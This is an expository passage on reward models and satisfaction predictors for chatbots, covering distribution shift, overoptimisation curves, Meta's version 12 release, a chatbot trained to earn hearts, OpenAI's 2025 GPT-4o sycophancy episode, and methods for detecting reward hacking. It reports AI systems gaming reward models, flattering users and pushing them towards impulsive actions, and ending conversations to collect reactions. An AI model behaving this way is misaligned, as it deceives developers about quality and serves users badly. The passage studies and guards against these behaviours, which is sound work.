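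The alternative is to leave silent users out, as Zhao and Jiang (2026) did for a sales assistant at ByteDance in *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*. Their predictor estimates whether the user's next message or action will show that the assistant resolved the problem. It was right more than 75% of the time on a test with about equal numbers of resolved and unresolved cases. That figure covers only conversations with a clear reaction, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the excluded users may have been dissatisfied. Even replies can be unclear, and one rule the predictor learned is that "OK" may mean only that the user has received the answer, not that they accept it.

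### The case for user signals

Despite these faults, user signals come from people with a real need, using the product the company wants to measure, and they are more numerous than any annotations the company could pay for. Zhao and Jiang argue that an LLM judge may apply generic preferences that differ from those of the product's users. Annotators might also do this, for example by rewarding a thorough answer when the user wanted a quick fix. Chu and colleagues found that outsiders and users rated the same search conversations differently, which gives this concern some support but does not show that different priorities were the cause.

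Annotators also disagree. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of chatbot responses and trained a reward model on the unanimous choices. The model matched 71% of unanimous labels on new pairs, but only 59% of labels from one randomly chosen annotator.

The AI overview study gives further evidence that experts' criteria can differ from what users rate. On the search engine data, automatic scores for an overview's faithfulness to its sources correlated with users' ratings at only 0.03 to 0.08, while scores for the answer's relevance correlated at 0.23 to 0.32. But users may care about faithfulness and be unable to tell when it is missing. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits. A predictor trained on users' behaviour would learn little about errors they never noticed.

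Meta takes its main reward from annotators' choices because it can control their quality. It uses the models that predict thumbs-ups and continued conversation only to help rank candidate responses for the training data.

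## Newer models and optimisation against the predictor

A satisfaction predictor can lose accuracy even if the product and its users stay the same. When a company replaces its chatbot's language model, the new model may write responses unlike any the predictor learned from. The problem is worse if the company trains the new model to raise the predictor's score, because that training also favours responses the predictor overrates.

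Developers usually train a policy to raise its average score while penalising it for moving too far from the original policy, $\pi_0$. The policy that strikes the best balance is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/k}$$

where $\hat r$ is the predictor's score and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore reweights the original policy's responses, and *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects this to importance weighting under covariate shift. In this case the predictor's own scores determine the weights.

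Suppose all of a chatbot's possible responses are equally satisfying, but the predictor scores 1% of them three points too high. With a penalty of $k = 1$, training makes each overrated response about 20 times as likely relative to the others, and the overrated responses' share grows from 1% to 17%. With a weaker penalty, $k = 0.5$, it grows to 80%. Before training, an error in 1% of responses would barely affect the predictor's measured accuracy.

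### Accuracy on the next month's data

Nie and colleagues measured how well the reward models for Meta's character chatbots worked on newer data. They gathered annotators' choices in four batches between September and December 2024, training a new reward model after each one on all the data collected so far. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators who had read a recorded conversation and compared possible replies to its last message.

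| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on the October batch, and its accuracy changed little on the next two batches. Most of the loss came within a month, so a company that checked its reward model once a quarter would find the problem late.

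The results were worse when annotators chatted with the characters themselves and compared replies at each turn. On these chats, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to 50.3% on the October batch, which is no better than guessing. The October model's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 51.0% on the November batch.

Meta released a new version of the chatbot between batches, so unfamiliar responses probably explain part of the drop. But other things changed too. The chatbots started generating images on request in September, and unprompted at the end of that month. The prompts came partly from recent conversations, in which newer chatbots had written the earlier turns. Meta also revised some of its questions to annotators as new features and failures appeared, although it kept the guidelines largely the same. To isolate the effect of the new responses, Meta could have tested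 the old reward model on new responses to old prompts, but Nie and colleagues do not report such a test.

Retraining restored the lost accuracy without harming performance on older data. The December model scored between 73.5% and 75.4% on all four batches of recorded conversations. If annotators' standards had changed sharply, a single model would probably not have fit both the old and new choices well, so the earlier drop looks more like covariate shift than concept shift. Three more months of choices raised accuracy on the September batch by less than two points, which suggests that each batch mostly improved predictions for its own kind of conversation.

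Recent data also helped when Meta trained the chatbot itself. In a live test, Nie and colleagues compared a chatbot trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations with one trained on prompts from earlier versions. The recent prompts raised engagement depth (activity per active user) by 10.6% and engagement breadth (how regularly people use the chatbots) by 1.6%.

### Overoptimisation curves

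Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against one of these reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

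The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. The researchers described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the responses have moved. For picking the best of $n$ responses and for reinforcement learning, the formulas are

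$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rate falls. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Picking the best of $n$ responses gives a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, picking the best of 20 responses raises the gold score by 0.92. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 responses and falls to 0.81 with 10,000.

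Random errors alone would not necessarily cause this fall. If the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the share of the predicted gain that is real is

$$\frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

If the true score and the prediction error have equal variances, half the predicted gain is real, and the true score keeps rising with the predicted score. Gao and colleagues attribute the true score's eventual fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length after extra words stop helping.

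Later simulations have mostly shown the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and tested how much additional preference data helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score each could achieve. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, the 500-fold increase in data would raise the peak gain by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with $\ln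 M$, so ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to the limit.

The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns, because a curve based on $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from the original policy, and they suggest testing the result with human preferences and policy training.

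Retraining the reward model as the policy changes reduces the damage from overoptimisation but does not eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising a policy. Heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below zero in the first round, but by the fourth the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Pooling the preferences from every round, as in Meta's approach, worked best, but most methods improved little after the third round.

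Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable. Policies that had already overoptimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. These experiments used simulated preferences and a policy with only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different in a real product.

Overoptimisation can follow different curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes cases where true quality rises throughout optimisation, falls immediately, or falls before rising. The damage depends on whether the predictor's errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common. A constant error, for example, does no harm because it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

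*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a case with no sign of overoptimisation. The policy was a small language model answering questions, and its reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This was a fairly mild test, however, because in 57% of the training groups the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, which gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. The questions also had an answer key, and there is no equivalent for satisfaction.

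The length of training can also matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty reward functions for simulated control tasks, then trained new policies on the corrected functions for longer than it had during the correction. The longer training made the policy worse in a glucose monitoring task but better in a pandemic simulation. A predictor's valid range may therefore need to include a limit on how long developers train against it.

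### Version 12 and the 65% rule

Meta's releases show what can happen when a chatbot optimised against a reward model is deployed to real users. For each new version of the character chatbot, Nie and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's response higher than the previous version's.

Before the public launch, Meta also asked annotators to compare successive versions. Across six versions, annotators preferred the new one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The reward model's predicted win rates were 53.6% to 57.6%, higher than the annotators' figure every time and by about five points on average. Overoptimisation could explain this gap, but so could noise in the annotators' choices, which pulls their figures towards 50%.

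After the launch, Meta tested each version on live users for a week. The table compares the reward models' win rates with the changes in engagement.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
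| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and was the only version to reduce engagement depth. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its responses above version 11's on 70.7% of prompts, while the one trained on internal traffic, from Meta's staff and contractors, did so on 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the chatbot to produce responses that the user-traffic reward model could not score reliably. They now aim for win rates of about 60% and treat 65% as the upper limit.

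The table only weakly supports that limit. Versions 11, 12 and 14 had win rates above 65% on user traffic, so a strict limit would have blocked all three, yet versions 11 and 14 were among the most successful releases. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14's win rate on user traffic was 68.1%. Elsewhere they mention keeping win rates below 70%, which version 14 met.

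Even the failure was modest, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5.6% to −0.2% for the change in depth and hardly any change in breadth. Meta also kept retraining its reward models, so a 65% win rate in March may not represent the same amount of optimisation as one in October.

The gap between the two win rates is a more promising warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But version 12 is the only failure, so many rules would separate it from the rest. It would be sensible to test versions that exceed the 65% limit more closely rather than reject them outright, since they could include a company's best releases.

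Even a perfect rule of this kind would protect only engagement. If a new version gave people what they wanted in fewer messages, engagement depth might fall while satisfaction rose.

Training problems do not always come from the reward model. In another experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using them could not raise the chatbot's score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and they now also clean up the training prompts.

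### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In the simulations, the gold model's score defines what counts as good, but the labels in real products can poorly reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues identify this mismatch as a separate source of overoptimisation and as the main limitation of their study.

Han and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and live Love reactions across ten chatbot versions that Meta had not trained directly to earn those reactions. The researchers then trained three otherwise identical versions, giving the predictor a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in the reward, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

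| Weight on the predictor | Average predicted score | Change in live Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

At the higher weight, the chatbot began to overuse sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye while the user typed gibberish. The version trained at the lower weight also answered one user's greeting with a farewell. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

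The predictor was still fairly accurate about hearts. Its average score rose by 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, compared with increases of 9.7% and 28% in the live test. The predicted increases are larger, but both fall within the live test's margin of error. The farewells raised the score because users do leave hearts on them. The problem in this experiment was that hearts were a poor measure of satisfaction.

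This explains how training on a predictor with a correlation of 0.95 could still produce unwanted farewells. The ten earlier versions differed for reasons unrelated to the predictor, and versions with a warmer tone probably earned more hearts. As long as no version said goodbye much more than the others, the predictor's higher scores for farewells could not affect the ranking. Training on the predictor then rewarded farewells directly, and their frequency rose almost fourfold. The correlation therefore supports using the predictor to compare versions that Meta developed for other reasons, but is poor evidence that it would work as a training target.

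Meta had a reasonable argument for choosing hearts. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But those users were leaving hearts on ordinary responses. A chatbot that earns extra hearts by ending conversations early may not keep more users, and the reported results of the live test don't show whether it did.

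Han and colleagues consider the lower weight the better balance because it avoided the repeated goodbyes with only a small drop in the helpfulness score. They also suggest rewarding hearts only for responses that already score well on helpfulness. A farewell would then earn the reward when the user is leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

### The 2025 sycophancy episode

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version the next day.

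According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says this feedback can favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the model's sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company does not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to measure its effect. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), more broadly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

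The thumbs data may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad plan may give the response a thumbs-up and regret the plan a month later. A predictor of thumbs-ups could then correctly predict the immediate reaction but give a high score to a response that served the user badly. More ratings of the same kind would not correct this.

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the launch. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-ups, it should have done well on the test whether or not it had become sycophantic. Meta was better placed to detect the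 problem with version 12, because its main reward came from annotators' choices while its live test measured engagement.

The clearest warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The company now says it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the live tests look good.

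## Warning signs computed from the predictor and its inputs

Expert testers gave the clearest warning about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but testers can read only a tiny share of what a chatbot writes. Automatic detectors can check every response. Several need no ratings from the target context and instead use the predictor's scores, its internal representations or its past errors. None of these can detect pure concept shift, because the conversations look the same whether or not people's standards have changed.

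Some detectors flag unfamiliar inputs, while others flag the predictor's likely mistakes. Suppose a reward model compares 1,000 pairs of responses, of which 100 concern an unfamiliar subject. It picks the wrong response in 20% of the familiar pairs and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, for a total of 210 errors. A detector that flagged exactly the 100 unfamiliar pairs would detect unfamiliarity perfectly but find only 30 of the 210 errors. The reward model would be right on the other 70 flagged pairs.

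### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues, who measured how translation affects a reward model, also tried to detect the translated text. For two responses with scores $r_0$ and $r_1$, they computed the energy score

$$S = -\ln\big(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\big)$$

A high value is a warning sign. The calculation takes almost no compute. It needs only the two scores, so it works even if the developer keeps the reward model's weights and training data secret.

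The method comes from classification, where a model's output for a class tends to rise as an input looks more like that class's training examples. Low outputs for every class therefore suggest an unfamiliar input. But a reward model's outputs are supposed to measure quality, so two bad responses of a familiar kind also produce a high energy score.

| Translated text | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection |
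|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompts only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

These results are better than guessing, but the score is a poor warning sign for single comparisons. If 100 of 1,000 pairs had translated summaries, a threshold that flagged 95 of them would also flag about 640 of the 900 ordinary pairs.

The energy score is more useful for detecting a change in a product's overall traffic. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 73% means translated summaries score about 0.87 standard deviations higher on average. That is a weak signal for one pair, but averages over 100 pairs of each kind would differ by about six standard errors. A company would still have to find out whether the inputs had become unfamiliar or the responses worse.

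Heavier scrambling of the text made detection easier. Unfortunately, the reward model was most overconfident on slightly scrambled summaries, where detection is harder.

This experiment tested only whether the score detects unfamiliar text. Translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by only two points, so even a perfect detector of translated prompts would mostly flag comparisons on which the model is about as accurate as usual.

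Training on people's choices also leaves the level of the energy score undetermined. If a reward model's scores include an offset $c(x)$ for each prompt, the energy score becomes

$$-\ln\big(e^{r_0 + c(x)} + e^{r_1 + c(x)}\big) = -\ln\Big(e^{c(x)}\big(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\big)\Big) = S - c(x)$$

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give an energy of −2.3, while scores of 7.0 and 6.0 give −7.3, although both pairs imply the same 73% preference for the first response. A threshold chosen on refund questions might therefore flag almost all coding questions, or none. The offsets a network learns evidently don't mask the signal in summarisation, but the training objective doesn't ensure this for other prompts.

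### Distance from familiar responses

A developer with access to a reward model's internals can measure how far a response's representation lies from those of familiar responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use this to detect reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better responses. Their method has four steps:

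1. Collect responses from the chatbot before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their representations.
2. For a new response with representation $s$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$. This counts a deviation more heavily in directions where familiar responses hardly vary.
3. Convert $D^2$ into the probability that a familiar response would lie at least this far out. If the representations follow a multivariate bell curve, $D^2$ has a chi-squared distribution, which gives this probability.
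4. Flag the response if the probability is below a threshold such as 1%.

With a two-dimensional representation, for example, a $D^2$ of 10 has a probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, so the detector would flag the response. It should flag about 1% of responses if nothing has changed. A much higher share is a warning about the whole training run. When the researchers trained chatbots against a standard reward model, the flagged share stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

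Computing the distance takes little processing, but the method needs a reward model trained to compress each representation, keeping only information that helps predict people's choices. In the compressed representation, hacked responses stood out across four language models and 15 datasets. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Two simpler measures, Euclidean and cosine distance, did not separate the hacked responses clearly either. So a company can't assume that distances in an off-the-shelf reward model will be informative.

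Miao and colleagues checked whether the outliers were bad responses, which comes closer to testing for predictor error than the energy score experiment did. However, GPT-4 judged the responses against a list of known problems, such as excessive caution, repetition and straying off the subject, so the results do not show whether the distance would be a warning sign of kinds of hacking not on the list.

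A large distance could also mean that the chatbot has learned to do something new and useful. Ordinary responses stayed close to the familiar ones in these experiments, but if a chatbot started asking good clarifying questions, those questions might be far from the familiar responses.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, usually on the same data with different random seeds. Each model scores the response, and a large spread between the scores is a warning sign. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models with identical settings and data, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

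Some of that spread may be harmless, because reward models with different offsets can still rank every pair of responses the same way. Comparing the difference between two responses' scores across the ensemble removes the offsets, and Eisenstein and colleagues limited them with a training penalty.

An ensemble of five full reward models takes five times the computation of one. Developers often reduce the computation by sharing one language model among the members and training only several small output layers, but this also gives the members more in common.

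A low spread is weak evidence that the scores are right, because the members may share an error. The error of ensemble member $k$ can be written as

$$e_k = b + \epsilon_k$$

where $b$ is the error common to all members and $\epsilon_k$ is specific to one. The spread depends only on the $\epsilon_k$. If every member learned from the same data that longer answers are better, all five might give 4.5 to a padded answer that deserves a 3. The ensemble would be 1.5 points too high and would show no disagreement at all. Different pretraining seeds make the members less alike, but they can't remove a misleading pattern from shared training data.

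Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* that ensembles can miss unfamiliar data. They trained five reward models on general preference data and measured the average spread of the models' scores on ordinary chat and on five specialised datasets: two of maths, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The spread was about the same on all of them. The test covered only unfamiliarity, not accuracy, so the similar spread would be a failure only if the ensemble was also less accurate on the specialised data.

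### Uncertainty from a single model

A Bayesian output layer estimates uncertainty without training several models. It keeps track of which features the training data have tested. In the version described in *RewardUQ* (2026), the score is a weighted sum of the features in a representation $z$, and the uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top$$

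where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ represent the preferred and rejected responses in training pair $i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how uncertain the layer is before it has any data. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1, that differences in length contribute 99 to $H$, and that no training pair differed in its use of Hindi technical terms. The uncertainty from one unit of length is then $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, while the uncertainty from one unit of the Hindi feature is 1. The extra cost is one matrix and a short calculation per response.

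*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar layer in a model that takes the prompt and both responses together and predicts the gap between their scores, which avoids the problem of offsets. The method also separates epistemic uncertainty from a close contest between two responses. A better judge may resolve epistemic uncertainty, but it can't settle a comparison on which people disagree.

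This is one of the few studies to test whether a warning sign tracks both unfamiliar data and errors. The researchers trained the model on about 6,800 pairs. Its uncertainty was consistently higher on two outside benchmarks than on data like its training set, and on both benchmarks, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The researchers then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower LLM judge, and compared the results with those from sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench.

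| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge achieved 69% of the gain from judging every pair, compared with 45% for random pairs. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, about 3,000 seconds compared with 2,600, so the advantage per unit of time is somewhat smaller.

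The benefit of sending uncertain cases to another judge depends on that judge being more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 was far more accurate than the reward model on maths (95.7% versus 59.5%), but the gap was smaller on chat (76.8% versus 67.1%). For satisfaction, an LLM judge may be no more accurate than the predictor, since the LLM judges that read OpenHands sessions agreed only weakly with users. In that case, people should judge the uncertain cases.

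### Rewards as distributions

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model, or PURM, predicts a bell curve for each response instead of a single score. The curve has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that people prefer the first of two responses is the average of $\sigma_{\text{logistic}}(z)$, the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, over a score gap $z$ drawn from a bell curve with

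$$\text{mean } \mu_1 - \mu_2, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

Ordinary preference data can train both the mean and the width of each curve. A narrower curve lowers the loss when the preferred response has the higher mean, and a wider curve lowers it when the other response does. The model therefore learns to give wide curves to the kinds of response it often ranks incorrectly.

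Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much a response's curve overlaps with those of many other responses. They do not use $\sigma$ directly, because whether a curve is wide enough to matter depends on how far apart the means are. Two curves with means of 0 and 2 have an overlap of 0.61 if both standard deviations are 1, and 0.14 if both are 0.5.

PURM needs only one model, and its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary reward model and 84.8% for the average of five. Its uncertainty was higher on all five specialised datasets than on ordinary chat. As the researchers reversed more of the training labels, uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell. This is what should happen, because reversing every label gives preferences that are consistent, although opposite to the original ones.

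However, curves also overlap more when their means are close, so a dataset of equally good maths answers would look uncertain even if the model's uncertainty about each score were low. This may explain some of the rise on specialised data. The measure also compares responses to different prompts, so arbitrary offsets can affect it. Like the ensemble test, this one did not measure whether the more uncertain responses were the ones PURM scored wrongly.

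### Four methods on equal terms

Most researchers test their own method with their own data and base model, which makes the results hard to compare. *RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same procedure: an ensemble of small output layers, an ensemble of lightly adapted language models, a Bayesian output layer, and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout scores a response several times with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and uses the spread of the scores to estimate uncertainty.

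Each method gives an interval around a response's score, and a comparison counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. A good method marks many correct comparisons and few wrong ones as confident. The study therefore tests how well the methods predict error on RewardBench, with training data from three other preference datasets.

The Bayesian layer ranked highest in most settings, but it ranked below the ensemble of output layers after training on one of the three datasets. The size of the language model and its starting point mattered most. Methods that leave the language model unchanged, including the Bayesian layer, did much better when they started from an existing reward model than from a general-purpose one. This makes sense, because an output layer can detect an unfamiliar response only if the language model's representation contains what makes it unfamiliar.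 When the starting point was a general-purpose model, the two methods that adjust the language model did better.

The existing reward models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, so part of their advantage may come from having more data. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. A company choosing a detector would do well to start with a good reward model before considering which uncertainty method to add.

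### Conformal prediction

The methods so far produce numbers that do not say how far off a prediction is likely to be. Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval that should contain the true rating with a chosen probability. It needs some ratings from the source context that the developer did not use for training, but none from the target. With 99 such ratings, it works as follows:

1. Run the predictor on the 99 chats and record the size of each error.
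2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.8 stars.
4. Add and subtract this amount from each new prediction. A predicted 4.1 gets an interval from 3.3 to 4.9.

The interval contains the true rating at least 90% of the time if the new chat is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the 100 errors, old and new, are equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90. If it does, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error. Ties can only raise the coverage. For $n$ old errors and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the rank to use is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.

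This works even with a poor predictor, though the intervals will be wide. But the 90% is an average over all chats. If nine chats in ten are simple and their intervals are right 95% of the time, the intervals for complex chats could be right only 45% of the time and the overall figure would still be 90%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the interval's width to each response. Its reward model predicts many quantiles of the rating, such as the values that 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings would fall below. These quantiles divide the rating scale into slices of equal probability. For each past rating, the method starts with the narrowest block and counts how many adjacent slices it takes to cover the true value. The usual rank rule then sets the number of slices for new responses. When the predicted ratings vary widely, the slices are wide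 and so is the interval.

To test the method, the researchers measured its average error on the half of each test set with the narrowest intervals. They did the same for other methods, using each one's own predictions and uncertainty estimates.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, random half | 0.595 | 0.832 | 0.206 |
| Ensemble | 0.509 | 0.507 | 0.167 |
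| Weighted conformal prediction | 0.570 | 0.793 | 0.192 |
| Quantile-based method | 0.423 | 0.461 | 0.016 |

The quantile-based method had the lowest error on all three datasets. Its advantage may come partly from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, because the table reflects both. The test and training responses came from the same datasets, so the comparison only tests how well the methods predict error on familiar data. The main results do not include how often the intervals contained the true rating. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift during policy training may make the method less reliable.

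### When the errors double

Moving a predictor to a new context tends to break exchangeability. Suppose every error in the target context is twice as large as it would have been in the source. An interval of ±0.8 stars then contains the true rating only if the source error would have been at most 0.4 stars. If the source errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, coverage falls from 90% to 59%. The intervals keep their old width, so a dashboard would still label each one "90%".

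Predictors can make larger errors on unfamiliar data. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that a process reward model made substantially larger errors on an unfamiliar set of geometry problems than on problems like its training data. Its scores were also too high when a different AI model solved the problems, and this bias was stronger on unfamiliar problems. An upward bias is especially harmful because it moves the whole interval away from the true value.

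Importance weighting can repair the intervals if the errors grew only because the mix of conversations changed. Suppose 90% of the source chats concern refunds and 10% concern coding, while the target has equal numbers of each. Errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars for refunds and 1 star for coding. The source cut-off of 0.90 stars covers only 78% of target ratings. Weighting counts each coding error nine times as much as a refund error and sets the cut-off so that 90% of the total weight lies below it. The cut-off rises to about 1.31 stars, which restores 90% coverage.

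The weighted method also gives the new chat a weight and treats its unknown error as the largest. If coding made up only 0.1% of the source, a new coding chat would have more weight than all 99 past errors combined. The interval would then cover the entire rating scale, which is useless as an estimate but a good warning. Weighting can't correct for concept shift, and errors in the estimated weights can also make the coverage inaccurate.

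Training a policy against the predictor breaks exchangeability in a more damaging way, because it makes responses that the predictor overrates more common. A developer could reweight the past errors towards the new policy's responses, but few of the old responses may resemble the new ones.

### Penalties for uncertain rewards

Uncertainty estimates can also change how a policy trains. The simplest approach replaces the reward $r$ with

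$$r^* = r - \lambda u$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A response then needs a higher score to succeed if the reward model is unsure about it. The penalty matters only when uncertainty differs between responses, since subtracting the same amount from all of them leaves their order unchanged.

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot this way and had GPT-4o-mini compare the chatbot's responses with GPT-4o's. The chatbot's win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 training steps with PURM's penalty, compared with 49.1% after 640 steps with an ordinary reward model. The best of three ensemble methods reached 50.3%. A penalty five times as strong kept the chatbot from learning a stable strategy.

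Banerjee and colleagues instead penalise moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$, and make this penalty larger for responses whose scores have a higher variance $\sigma^2$. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/(\beta \sigma^2(x,y))}$$

where $\beta$ sets the overall strength. With $\beta = 1$, a response with a score of 4 and a variance of 4 has an exponent of 1, while one with a score of 2 and a variance of 1 has an exponent of 2. Training therefore favours the more certain response. Offsets matter again here, because subtracting 5 from both scores changes the exponents to −0.25 and −3 and reverses the preference.

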